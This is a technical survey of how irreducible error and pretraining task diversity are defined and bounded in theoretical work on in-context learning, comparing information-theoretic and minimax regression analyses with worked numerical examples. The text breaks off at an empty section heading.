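# Irreducible Error in In-Context Learning under Finite Pretraining Task Diversity

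## Pretraining tasks, prompts and the parts of the error

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to perform a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The model is usually a transformer, the neural network design behind large language models. If a user types a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a language model will often supply the missing translation, even if it was never trained on that list. GPT-3 made this ability widely known in 2020. Models such as TabPFN have since extended it beyond text by taking a table of data as their prompt and filling in the missing outputs.

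A few examples rarely determine the task, so some error remains however good the pretraining is. Several groups of theorists have tried to work out how much, mostly for regression, in which the model predicts a number, because "task" and "error" then have exact definitions. But "irreducible error" can refer to at least two quantities, and "task diversity" to three properties of the pretraining data, so a claim that is true under one definition can be false under another.

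### Prompts and pretraining

A task is an unknown function f. A prompt for that task holds n example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and then a query x, an input without its output. Each output yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ is the function's value plus label noise with mean zero and variance σ². The model M takes the prompt P as input and returns one number, its prediction at the query. In linear regression, the most common test case, f(x) is the inner product of x with a weight vector w in d dimensions. A new task is then a new w, and a good prediction depends on inferring w from the n pairs.

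For pretraining, researchers choose a distribution over tasks, generate T prompts from it, and adjust the weights to minimise the average squared miss

(1/T) Σₜ (yₜ − M(Pₜ))²,

where Pₜ is the t-th prompt and yₜ the held-out output at its query. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, use this objective and draw a new task for every prompt. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, also draw a new task each time, but score the model at every position, so that one long prompt trains it to predict from one example, from two, and so on. For a sense of scale, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained an eight-layer transformer on linear tasks with d = 8, up to 16 examples per prompt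 and σ² = 0.25. Their standard run took 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each, or 128 million prompts.

The pretraining distribution acts as a prior, which in statistics means what one believes before seeing any data. When the examples in a prompt leave the task uncertain, a model lowers its average error by giving more weight to functions that were common in pretraining.

### Four ways to measure what is left

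One version of the squared error, E[(f(x) − M(P))²], compares the prediction with the true function, averaging over tasks, examples and queries. The other, E[(y − M(P))²], compares it with the noisy label. The noise at the query is independent of everything in the prompt, so the cross term in the expanded square vanishes and the second version equals the first plus σ². Because σ² does not depend on M, training on noisy labels favours the same predictor as training on true values.

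The constant noise term matters when comparing published numbers. Kim and colleagues, like Wakayama and Suzuki, train on noisy outputs but state their theorems for the true function. Raventós and colleagues measure loss against the noisy labels, so even a predictor given the true task would have a loss of 0.25. In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) start with the error against noisy labels, subtract the noise term and call the remainder excess risk.

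Text needs a different measure, since there is no numerical distance between two words. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses log loss. The predictor assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that follows. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.105, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693. This penalty already includes the effect of any randomness in the text itself.

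Bayes' rule combines a prior with the examples in the prompt to give a posterior, the updated probabilities of the candidate functions. Under squared error, the best single guess is the posterior mean of f(x), and the Bayes predictor outputs this mean for every prompt. Its remaining error is the posterior variance, which measures how much the candidate values of f(x) still spread around their mean given the prompt. No architecture or amount of training can beat the Bayes predictor on average over tasks drawn from that prior. Wakayama and Suzuki build their theory on splitting the total risk into this variance and a "Bayes gap", the mean squared difference between the trained model's prediction and the Bayes predictor's.

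Minimax risk does without a prior. For a class of functions F and a prompt of n examples it is

min over M of [ max over f in F of E(f(x) − M(P))² ].

Each method has a worst-case error, which is its largest error on any function in F. The minimax risk is the smallest of these worst-case errors (strictly, an infimum of suprema). It depends on the class F, the noise, the inputs and n, but not on how common any particular function is.

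If every task under the prior belongs to F, the average posterior variance cannot exceed the minimax risk of F, because the Bayes predictor's average error is no higher than the minimax method's, which is no higher than the minimax method's worst-case error. On a particular function, though, the Bayes predictor can do much worse than the minimax method.

### A constant observed with noise

A very small example includes all of this. Let f(x) = w for every x, so that a task is a single number and the inputs carry no information. Let w follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every observation have normal noise of variance 1. Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study how gradient training learns to estimate a location parameter like w in *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning*, with a second noise distribution mixed in to make the problem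 harder.

With normal distributions, precision (one over the variance) adds up. The prior contributes 1 and each observation contributes 1, so after n observations the posterior variance is 1/(n+1) and the posterior mean is the sum of the observations divided by n+1. For example, if n = 9 and the observations add up to 5.4, their average is 0.6 but the Bayes prediction is 0.54, as though there had been a tenth observation equal to zero. The posterior variance is 0.1.

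The minimax risk over all real w is 1/n, here 0.111, which Eppert and colleagues cite as a standard benchmark. The plain average of the observations attains it, with a risk of 1/9 for every w. The Bayes predictor's risk varies with w. Noise contributes 9/100 and the pull towards zero contributes w²/100, so the risk is (9 + w²)/100, which is 0.09 at w = 0 and 0.18 at w = 3. Since w² averages 1 under the prior, the average risk is again 0.1. The Bayes predictor has lower risk than the plain average when w lies within about 1.45 of zero, which happens in roughly 85 per cent of draws. Further out its risk is higher, and the difference grows without bound as w moves away from zero.

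Noise also contributes to the error, because a new observation varies around w with variance 1 even when w is known. The expected squared error against noisy labels is 1.1 for the Bayes predictor and 1.111 for the plain average.

More context lowers the posterior variance and the minimax risk, which are 0.01 and 0.0101 at n = 99. More pretraining on the same distribution lowers neither, because neither depends on the model, but it can bring the model's predictions closer to the Bayes predictor's. If a model has learned to output the plain average, for example, its predictions differ from the Bayes predictor's by 1/90, or 0.011, in mean square, and better training could remove that difference. Neither more context nor more pretraining reduces the noise of 1.

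Which of these numbers is called irreducible is partly a matter of convention, and papers differ. Jeon and colleagues use the word for the error that remains even with full knowledge of the task, which in this example corresponds to the noise of 1 (their log loss expresses it as an entropy). Wakayama and Suzuki use it for the posterior variance, here 0.1, because no choice of model affects it, but they add that a longer prompt does reduce it.

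### Three things called task diversity

Kim and colleagues draw a new task for each prompt, so T is both the number of tasks and the number of prompts. Raising T gives the model a fuller sample of the pretraining distribution. In the constant example, the model sees more values of w, and their distribution gets closer to the bell curve they are drawn from.

Raventós and colleagues instead draw a pool of K tasks once and reuse it for every prompt, with new inputs and new noise each time. They call K the "task diversity". Here T can grow without limit while K stays fixed. If the pool consists of four constants, −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.5, the predictor with the lowest pretraining error is a weighted average of those four numbers (the dMMSE estimator), no matter how many prompts are generated from the pool. Once the pool is fixed, this predictor does not depend on the bell curve the constants were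 drawn from.

A finite task pool also gives two test errors, one on new prompts for the pool's own tasks and one on new tasks from the underlying distribution. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, measure both, with a normal distribution as the underlying one, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For a fixed number of prompts, a larger pool also means fewer prompts per task. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) includes an experiment with 1.2 million prompts and pools of between 24 and 192 tasks, so each task appears in about 50,000 prompts in the smallest pool and about 6,250 in the largest.

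Kim and colleagues say their finding that every method does poorly when T is small agrees with a threshold in K that Raventós and colleagues observed. The parallel is loose, because Raventós and colleagues located their threshold, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, by generating more prompts from pools of a given size, which is impossible when every prompt has its own task. The extra prompts biased the model towards the pool's own tasks below the threshold and improved its predictions on new tasks above it.

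The remaining sense of diversity is breadth, meaning which functions can occur at all. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that some researchers count tasks within one function class, while others count the classes, such as linear functions, sparse linear functions and small neural networks. Breadth can also vary within a class. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) draw linear weight vectors from a cap on a sphere and widen the cap from 15 to 180 degrees. They separately vary the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) similarly separate the size of the task pool from the covariance of the distribution the tasks are drawn from.

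Increasing the number of pretraining tasks does not make up for a lack of variety among them. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) trained models on up to a million different linear tasks and then tested them on quadratic functions and small neural networks. Adding more linear tasks did not improve performance on these other functions.

### Notation

From here on, n is the number of examples in a prompt, T the number of pretraining prompts, K the number of tasks in a reused pool, J the number of task families in a mixed pretraining distribution, and d the input dimension. The original papers use these and several other letters in conflicting ways.

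| Work | n | T | K | J | Letters with another meaning there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | n | T | – | – | N: learned features; α: smoothness |
| Wakayama and Suzuki | k, at most p | N | – | T | M: the model; α: mixture weights, also a smoothness exponent |
| Ma and colleagues | n | T | – | number of difficulty levels | N: longest context; α: a difficulty level |
| Jeon and colleagues | τ, in tokens | M, in documents | N, the size of a mixture | – | T: tokens per document; d: vocabulary size |
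| Raventós and colleagues | K | N × B (steps × batch size) | M | – | D: input dimension |
| Turnbull and Simon | L | n | T | – | K: the kernel |
| Letey and colleagues | ℓ | n | k | – | α: ℓ/d; τ: n/d² |
| Eppert and colleagues | n | m | – | 2 | τ: family label; K: number of experts |

The symbol T is the easiest to misread because its meaning differs between papers. A large T means plenty of pretraining data in Kim and colleagues' paper and a long document in Jeon and colleagues' paper. In Wakayama and Suzuki's paper, it means more families to tell apart, and the error bound increases with T.

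The dispute over wider pretraining starts from a remark by Wakayama and Suzuki about the earlier result of Kim and colleagues. The claim is that when a model is pretrained on a wider class of functions than it meets at inference, its error at inference depends only on how hard the narrower class is.

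## Irreducible error as noise

Jeon and colleagues treat only the noise as irreducible. They count the error from too little pretraining as a separate term, which shrinks as the pretraining data grow. If this account applied unchanged to trained models, more pretraining data could remove the error caused by a finite set of pretraining tasks.

### Documents, tasks and what they share

The data in this account are a text corpus of T documents, each L tokens long. Document t has its own task parameters θₜ, which fix the probability of each next token given the tokens before it. The documents also share meta-parameters ψ. Given ψ, the θₜ are independent draws from one distribution, and a document carries information about ψ only through its own θₜ. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) give an example in a later monograph, *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, where each document comes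 from a language model that specialises in medicine, code, mathematics or law. There θₜ is the model behind document t, and ψ could specify how often each type of model occurs.

The predictor reads the corpus in order. Before each token, it assigns probabilities based on everything it has read so far, including earlier documents. Its error is the log loss averaged over all TL tokens. Reading the earlier documents is the pretraining, so there is no separate training phase. The Bayes predictor, which assigns each token its probability given all the tokens before it, has the lowest average loss.

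In a small example with two coins, one lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A document is a series of tosses of one coin, with each coin equally likely to be chosen, and θ is the choice of coin. A predictor that knows the coin gives probability 0.9 to the likelier side. Its loss is 0.105 nats nine times in ten and 2.303 otherwise, for an average of 0.325 (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The best predictor that doesn't know the coin has an average loss of 0.693 on the first toss. After seeing that toss, it gives probability 0.82 to the same side coming up again, and its average loss falls to 0.471. Its excess over 0.325 therefore drops from 0.368 to 0.146. Over a document of any length, these excesses add up to at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the information needed to pick one coin out of two.

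### Splitting the loss with the chain rule

The general version uses entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor of X can reach, and H(X|Y) is the lowest for a predictor that also has Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the amount by which having Y lowers the loss. It satisfies the chain rule I(X; Y, Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), which means that having both Y and Z lowers the loss by as much as Y does alone, plus the further reduction from Z for a predictor that already has Y.

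Theorem 4.2 follows in four steps. Here Dₜ stands for the tokens of document t.

1. At each token, compare the Bayes predictor with one that also has θₜ. The better-informed predictor's average loss is the entropy of the token given θₜ and the earlier tokens. The Bayes predictor's extra loss is the mutual information between the token and the pair (θₜ, ψ), given everything read so far.
2. Add up the tokens of document t. By the chain rule the entropies sum to H(Dₜ|θₜ), and the extra losses sum to the information that Dₜ carries about (θₜ, ψ), given the earlier documents.
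3. Apply the chain rule again to split this extra loss in two. One part is whatever document t adds to the existing information about ψ. The other is I(Dₜ;θₜ|ψ), its information about its own task for a predictor that already has ψ. The earlier documents drop out of this part because, given ψ, they are independent of document t.
4. Add up the documents. The parts about ψ sum to I(corpus;ψ), while H(D|θ) and I(D;θ|ψ) are the same for every document.

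Dividing by the number of tokens gives an exact equality:

average loss = H(D|θ)/L + I(corpus;ψ)/(TL) + I(D;θ|ψ)/L.

The noise is the entropy H(D|θ)/L, which is 0.325 nats in the coin example. Jeon and colleagues call it irreducible because even an "omniscient" predictor, one that is given θ, incurs it. The name makes little difference to the mathematics. Jeon and colleagues mention only the other two components in the abstract of the conference version, and Jeon and Van Roy remove the noise from the start by measuring how far a predictor's loss exceeds the omniscient predictor's.

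The term I(corpus;ψ)/(TL) is the error due to finite pretraining. Every token in the corpus can help to estimate ψ, so this term is divided by the total number of tokens, TL. The term I(D;θ|ψ)/L is the error due to having to identify the task. It is divided only by the document's length, L, because tokens from other documents don't help with this. The chain rule holds for any sequence, so the derivation does not need the assumption, common in earlier bounds, that distant tokens are almost independent.

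When ψ and θ are discrete, the two estimation errors are at most H(ψ)/(TL) and H(θ|ψ)/L. Suppose the predictor must learn which of two possible proportions the coins occur in. The whole corpus can provide at most ln 2 nats of information about that. Over 1,000 documents of ten tosses each, learning the proportion adds at most 0.00007 nats of error per toss, while identifying the coin in each document adds up to 0.069.

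Continuous parameters would take infinitely many nats to specify exactly, so Jeon and colleagues use rate-distortion theory. They count the information in a rounded version of the parameters and add the loss that the rounding causes. In one of their examples, each document depends on a long vector that lies in a low-dimensional subspace common to all documents. If the vector has 1,000 entries and the subspace has 10 dimensions, the model has to learn a matrix of 10,000 numbers once, during pretraining, and then only 10 numbers from each document.

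*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) makes a similar split without task parameters. It gives the lowest total loss on a stationary sequence as the sequence's length times the long-run loss per token, plus the information that the past carries about the future. For a long run of tosses in the coin example, the long-run loss is 0.325 per toss and the information is ln 2 in total, because past tosses help to predict future ones only by revealing which coin is being tossed.

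### The loss on a new prompt

After pretraining, a new document D′ arrives. Its task θ′ comes from the same distribution as the others, and the predictor reads n of its tokens, where n is at most L. Theorem 4.7 bounds the average loss on these tokens:

loss ≤ H(D′|θ′)/n + I(corpus;ψ)/(Tn) + I(D′;θ′|ψ)/n.

Only the part about ψ involves an inequality. On average, each document adds no more information about ψ than the one before it, so the prompt cannot add more than the average pretraining document did. If ψ has an entropy of 1,000 nats and the prompt has 100 tokens, the part about ψ is at most 1 nat per token after ten pretraining documents and 0.00001 nats per token after a million.

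With enough documents, the remaining loss comes from the noise and from having to identify the task. A longer prompt lowers the second part per token. The posterior variance corresponds to this part, not to the noise. In the earlier example of a constant observed with noise, the posterior variance was 0.1 after nine observations, so the excess log loss on the tenth is ½ ln(1 + 0.1), or 0.048 nats.

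### A mixture of transformers

In a case closer to language models, Jeon and colleagues suppose that each document comes from one of K transformers. Each transformer counts as a single task, which many documents can share. Once the predictor has learned all K transformers, it only has to infer which one generated the prompt. This requires at most ln K nats of information in total, so having to identify the task adds at most ln(K)/n nats per token to the error. With K = 1,024 and n = 100, this is 6.93/100, or 0.069 nats per token.

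Doubling K adds only 0.007 to the bound, while halving the prompt length doubles the bound. The 0.069 is an average over the prompt, and much of the loss may come in the first few tokens, as with the coins. It also doesn't matter if some of the transformers are hard to tell apart, since confusing two that make similar predictions adds little loss.

The argument works only if ψ includes the weights of all K transformers. The original paper describes ψ as the probabilities with which the transformers occur. If ψ contained only those probabilities, a prompt would also have to supply the weights of the transformer that generated it, which could take far more than ln K nats. Jeon and Van Roy define ψ as the probabilities and all the weights, and obtain the same logarithmic term.

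So pretraining has to supply the weights, which is feasible only if documents reuse the same transformers. If every document came from a new transformer, each added document would also add weights to learn. Jeon and colleagues rule this out by placing a Dirichlet prior on the transformers' frequencies, with a sparsity parameter R much smaller than K. A few transformers then generate most of the documents. The expected number of different transformers behind T documents is about R ln(1 + T/R). For R = 100 and a million documents, this is about 921, even if K is a billion.

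Theorem 4.5 turns this into a bound on the average loss over the corpus, beyond the noise. If each transformer has W weights in q layers and a context window of C tokens, the bound is

R ln(1 + T/R) × [ln(TK) + W q ln(4C²TL²)] / (TL) + ln(K)/L.

The factor in front is the number of different transformers to learn. Inside the brackets, ln(TK) accounts for learning how often one of them occurs, and the rest accounts for learning its weights. The Dirichlet assumption keeps K inside logarithms, so the total stays manageable even for a huge mixture, as long as R is small.

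The bound can still be very loose, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the loss scales than for estimating its size. One example has R = 100, K = one billion, a million weights in four layers, and documents and context windows of 1,000 tokens. With a million documents, the bound is about 158 nats per token. The vocabulary in this setting can have at most 500 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of at most 6.2 nats. With a billion documents, the bound falls to 0.34 nats, including 0.02 from ln(K)/L.

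Jeon and colleagues support the mixture picture by citing experiments by Min and colleagues, who scrambled the labels of the examples in a prompt and found that language models did only slightly worse. This result fits the idea that a prompt mostly helps a model recognise a task it has already learned. But nobody knows K for a real language model, so such experiments cannot be used to test the rate ln(K)/n.

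### Predictors that are not exactly Bayesian

The main results assume an exact Bayesian predictor with the correct prior over ψ, and a new document generated by the same process as the corpus. They do not guarantee that gradient training produces such a predictor. Jeon and Van Roy defend the idealisation as a way to find the limits of information before dealing with computation. They also cite experiments in which Adam, a standard training algorithm, matched the theoretical rates on data from random networks with one hidden layer, but those experiments concerned ordinary supervised learning. For in-context learning, Wakayama and Suzuki bound a trained transformer's Bayes gap.

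In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues extend the decomposition to other predictors. Any predictor's loss equals the Bayes predictor's loss plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions, which measures how much log loss the wrong probabilities add. The appendix gives no estimate of this divergence for a trained transformer, but it gives a bound for a Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior over ψ. The extra loss per token is at most the KL divergence between the right and wrong priors, divided by TL. If the wrong prior gives the true ψ a probability of 1 in 1,000, the extra loss over the whole corpus is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

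If the wrong prior gives the truth no probability, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Jeon and Van Roy give an example in linear regression, with d weights of variance 1/d and label noise of variance σ². Their predictor's prior wrongly fixes the last weight at zero. The predictor learns the other weights from data, but an error of 1/(2dσ²) nats per observation remains, which they also call irreducible. With d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, this error is 0.25 nats. Assuming a larger noise variance, to account for the missing feature, reduces the error to 0.20 nats but cannot remove it.

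A finite task pool can create the same problem. The exact Bayesian predictor assigns some probability to unseen tasks, so a corpus with few tasks only slows its learning. The dMMSE estimator instead assigns zero probability to every task outside its pool. If pretraining leads a model to that estimator, the model's extra error on new tasks is not part of the ψ term, and generating more prompts from the same pool will not reduce it.

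## What remains after features are learned from a wider class

Jeon and colleagues distinguish what all tasks share, which a model can learn in pretraining, from what it must learn about the current task from the prompt. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction for regression. In their theory, the tasks share a set of basis functions, and each task combines them with its own coefficients. A transformer that has learned the basis functions as features needs the prompt only to estimate the coefficients. Its remaining error can then be much smaller than that of a method that doesn't know the basis.

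### Smoothness and Besov spaces

Kim and colleagues study nonparametric regression, in which the unknown function can have any shape as long as it is smooth enough, with smoothness measured by a number s. With s = 1, the function's value changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs. With s = 2, the same holds for its slope. Within a distance h of any point, a constant (for s = 1) or a straight line (for s = 2) therefore fits the function with an error of order hˢ.

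A simple calculation gives the minimax rate, the best worst-case rate any method can achieve. Suppose a method predicts f(x) from the examples within a distance h of the query. There are about nhᵈ of them, so the noise adds about 1/(nhᵈ) to the squared error, and the imperfect local fit adds about h²ˢ. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

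For example, let d = 2, s = 2 and n = 1,000. Then h is 0.32, about 100 examples are close enough to the query, and the rate is n^(−2/3), or 0.01. With s = 1, h falls to 0.18, about 32 examples are close enough, and the rate is n^(−1/2), or 0.032. These figures and the later ones for the same example ignore constants and logarithms.

Besov spaces use two more parameters, p and q, to describe functions that are smooth almost everywhere but rough in a few places. *High-Probability Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Besov Spaces via Online-to-Batch* (2026) describes them intuitively as functions with s derivatives in Lᵖ, with q allowing finer control. The formal definition uses differences such as f(x+h) − f(x), or f(x+2h) − 2f(x+h) + f(x) for higher smoothness. It measures their overall size by averaging their p-th powers over x and taking the p-th root. In the simplest case, q = ∞, a function has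 smoothness s if this size shrinks at least as fast as hˢ. A small p gives little weight to a rough spot that takes up little space, while p = ∞ counts only the largest difference.

The function |x − ½| has a single kink. Its second differences with step h are zero except on a stretch of length 2h around the kink, where they are of order h. Their L^p norm is therefore of order h × h^(1/p) = h^(1 + 1/p), so the function's smoothness is 1 + 1/p, which is 1 for p = ∞, 1.5 for p = 2 and 2 for p = 1.

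### Learned features and one attention layer

Every task in Kim and colleagues' theory has the form

f(x) = β₁ψ₁(x) + β₂ψ₂(x) + …,

with the same basis functions ψⱼ for all tasks and new random coefficients βⱼ for each prompt. In their first result, the basis functions are B-spline wavelets, which are small bumps made of polynomial pieces. At resolution k the bumps are about 2⁻ᵏ wide, and it takes about 2ᵏᵈ of them to cover the input space. The coefficients of finer bumps have smaller variances, at a rate that matches smoothness s.

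A deep neural network turns each input x into N features φ(x). One linear attention layer then makes the prediction

M(P) = φ(x)ᵀ Γ [ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢφ(xᵢ) ],

which the model clips to a fixed range. The bracket holds N numbers. If the features match the basis functions and are orthonormal, the j-th number is a noisy estimate of βⱼ, because averaging f(x)ψⱼ(x) over the inputs isolates that coefficient. The N × N matrix Γ corrects for overlap between features and shrinks uncertain coefficients towards zero.

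The earlier example of a constant observed with noise needs only one feature, φ(x) = 1. The matrix that Kim and colleagues use in their proof then reduces to the number n/(n+1), so the model makes the same prediction as the Bayes predictor.

Kim and colleagues analyse the φ and Γ that minimise the loss on T pretraining prompts, each with its own task. They do not show that gradient training finds this minimum. Theorem 4.5 bounds the expected squared error by a constant times

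N^(−2s/d) + (N log N)/n + (N² log N)/T.

The first term is the approximation error. N bumps of equal width are each about N^(−1/d) wide, so they cannot represent finer detail. The second term is the in-context error, which comes from estimating N coefficients, each with an error of order 1/n.

The third is the pretraining error. To bound it, Kim and colleagues treat a whole prompt as one data point in an ordinary regression problem. With T such data points, the error is at most on the order of the model class's complexity divided by T. The N² entries of Γ dominate this complexity, though Kim and colleagues suggest that a low-rank Γ could reduce the N² to N.

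More features reduce the first term but increase the other two. With d = 2, s = 2, n = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the best of these three choices is N = 10:

| Features N | Approximation error, 1/N² | In-context error, N/n | Pretraining error, N²/T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.121 |

In general, the model reaches the minimax rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when N is of order n^(d/(2s+d)) and there are at least n^((2s+2d)/(2s+d)) tasks. Adding more tasks reduces only the pretraining error. Reducing the other two terms together requires both longer prompts and more features. If tasks are scarce, the pretraining error dominates, and the best choice of N gives an error of order T^(−s/(s+d)). In the example, 100 tasks would give an error of 0.1, and a longer prompt would not reduce it.

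The bound applies to the average error over the pretraining distribution, not the worst case. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not make the problem easier, because their coefficient variances shrink about as slowly as the function class allows. The average task is then nearly as hard as the worst one, at least in how fast the error shrinks. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a small error on every function.

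The rate gets worse quickly as d grows, unless the function is much smoother in some directions than in others. For that case, Kim and colleagues replace s/d with s̃, where 1/s̃ is the sum of 1/sᵢ over the directions, and the rate becomes n^(−2s̃/(2s̃+1)). Two directions of smoothness 2 give s̃ = 1 and the same error of 0.01 as before. If one of them has smoothness 20 instead, the error falls to 0.0044. Kim and colleagues also prove a similar result for inputs that are themselves long sequences, with a transformer as the feature network.

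The experiments compared the simplified model with a version using softmax attention and with a full two-layer transformer. On wavelet tasks with 512 pretraining prompts of 512 examples each, all three models reached nearly zero training loss. Test error fell with more features and longer prompts, and adding tasks tended to narrow the gap between training and test error, up to a threshold. These results support the direction of each effect, but not the exponents in the theorem.

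### A rougher shared basis

In Theorem 4.5 the basis functions are standard wavelets, which are known without any pretraining. Pretraining can contribute more in Corollary 4.8, where the shared basis functions are unknown members of a wider space with smoothness s₀ < s (τ and α in the paper). The coefficients still shrink at the rate for smoothness s.

Here s describes how quickly the coefficients shrink along the shared basis, and the tasks themselves can be as rough as the basis functions. A method that has only the prompt must allow for any function of smoothness s₀, so its worst-case rate is n^(−2s₀/(2s₀+d)). With s₀ = 1 in the running example, this is 0.032. A method that knows the basis can reach 0.01. (The corollary requires s₀ > d/p, so p must be above 2 in this example.)

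For the pretrained transformer, the bound becomes

N^(−2s/d) + (N log N)/n + (N^(1+(s+d)/s₀) log³N)/T.

The first two terms are the same as before, and s₀ appears only in the pretraining error. The new exponent comes from the size of the feature network. For the bound to hold, the network must reproduce each basis function with an error of about N^(−1−s/d), which is 0.01 for N = 10. Approximating a function of smoothness s₀ with an error of δ takes about δ^(−d/s₀) wavelets, which is 10,000 for each basis function and 100,000 for all ten. This total divided by T is 0.01 when T is 10 million.

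With that many tasks, the error again falls at the rate for s, n^(−2/3), instead of the n^(−1/2) available from the prompt alone. The roughness of the basis means that more pretraining is needed, but it does not slow the model's learning from a prompt. Since test tasks come from the same distribution as pretraining tasks, this result alone does not establish the general claim about wider pretraining classes.

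Corollary 5.2 gives a lower bound for any method that learns from T pretraining prompts and then a test prompt, whatever its architecture. Its worst-case error is at least of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + (nT)^(−2s₀/(2s₀+d)).

The second term is the minimax rate for estimating one function of smoothness s₀ from nT examples. Even a method that pools every example from every prompt can't learn a shared basis function faster than this rate. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any method can tell many candidate functions apart when the data carry little information about which is correct.

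With very few tasks, the extra term is of the same order as the error without pretraining. It falls to 0.01 at T = n^((s−s₀)d/((2s+d)s₀)), which here is n^(1/3), or 10 tasks. The upper bound requires n^(7/3) tasks, or 10 million. The table compares the two pretraining terms, with N = 10 in the upper bound.

| Tasks T | Extra term in the lower bound | Pretraining error in the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
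| 1 | 0.032 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The model clips its predictions, so the large values in the last column show only that the bound is uninformative there. A smaller N helps when tasks are scarce. With 1,000 tasks and two features, the three terms of the upper bound add up to about 0.28, while the lower bound is 0.011.

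Kim and colleagues leave this gap open. Their theorem shows that 10 million tasks are sufficient, but that may be far more than necessary. The lower bound does not show that ten tasks are enough. Part of the gap probably arises because the upper bound counts each pretraining prompt as a single data point, while the lower bound allows for information from all n examples in it. The two bounds also concern slightly different problems, since for the lower bound Kim and colleagues assume normal noise and use a generalised setting in which the basis functions act on separate blocks of inputs.

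### Tasks with rough spots in different places

Kim and colleagues point out that their model is limited when p is below 2. The feature network processes each input separately, without using the outputs in the prompt, so the model uses the same N features for every task. This is inefficient for functions with isolated rough spots. If each task has a kink in a different place, a good approximation needs fine bumps near that kink and coarse ones elsewhere, but a fixed set of features needs fine bumps everywhere to cover every task.

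For any fixed set of N features, the worst-case approximation error (before squaring) is at least of order N^(−s/d + 1/p − 1/2) when p is below 2. If the wavelets could be chosen ideally for each function, it would be of order N^(−s/d). For functions on a line with s = 2 and p = 1, a class that includes the kink, fixed features behave as if the smoothness were 1.5, which is the kink's smoothness measured at p = 2. Balancing approximation error against in-context error then gives a rate of n^(−3/4), or 0.0056 at n = 1,000, compared with a minimax rate of n^(−4/5), or 0.0040. The difference is larger for rougher functions. As s approaches 1, the lower limit in the theory when p = 1, the two figures approach 0.032 and 0.01 at the same n.

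More pretraining can't remove this error from Kim and colleagues' model. But a model with fixed weights can still compute features that depend on the prompt, so being unable to update at inference doesn't by itself limit in-context learning, or other meta-learning methods, to fixed representations, as Kim and colleagues claim it does. For example, wavelet thresholding, a classical method, is a fixed rule for turning examples into predictions, but it keeps only the coefficients that stand out from the noise in the data at hand. It attains the minimax rate for p below 2, up to logarithmic factors. A transformer with more layers could in principle approximate such a rule.

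In a different setting, Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* that a trained transformer can adapt its features. Each task is a single-index function, f(x) = g(⟨β, x⟩), which depends on the input only through its projection onto a direction β. All tasks share the same g, but β changes from prompt to prompt. A kernel method uses fixed features, so it has to cover every possible direction, whereas a method that first finds β from the prompt then has only a one-dimensional problem to solve.

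Nishikawa and colleagues study a transformer with one softmax attention layer followed by a nonlinear network. They pretrain it with one gradient step on the attention weights and then ridge regression on the output weights. They show that, after enough pretraining tasks, the attention layer's output is approximately a constant plus a power of ⟨β, x⟩ for the β of the current prompt. If β always lies in an r-dimensional subspace, the number of examples the model needs grows as a power of r, not of the input dimension d.

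The size of that power depends on how easily the outputs reveal β. For example, let g(z) = z³ − 3z, where z is standard normal. The average of z·g(z) is zero, so the outputs are uncorrelated with the projection z. But their signs are correlated with it, since the average of z times the sign of g(z) is about −0.44. Softmax attention applies an exponential to the outputs, and a nonlinear transformation like this can reveal the direction β.

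Nishikawa and colleagues also trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on this cubic function and found that the number of examples it needed to reach a set error grew as d to the power of about 1.13 to 1.16. When d doubles, the model needs about 2.2 times as many examples, while the limit on kernel methods grows eightfold. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* compares two learners on the same data. One applies a fixed feature map before linear attention, much like Kim and colleagues' model after pretraining. The other applies attention first and then a learned nonlinear function. The second learner's error undergoes a single transition when the prompt length is proportional to d, after which the learner can use all components of g at once.

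These results show that fixed weights do not always imply fixed features. They do not give the minimax rate for Besov functions with p below 2, which have a different structure. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) notes that Nishikawa and colleagues don't prove that the error vanishes as the prompt grows. The 2025 paper proves that the error vanishes for a model that fine-tunes some of its weights on each test prompt, which is not strictly in-context learning.

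### Fewer pretraining tasks

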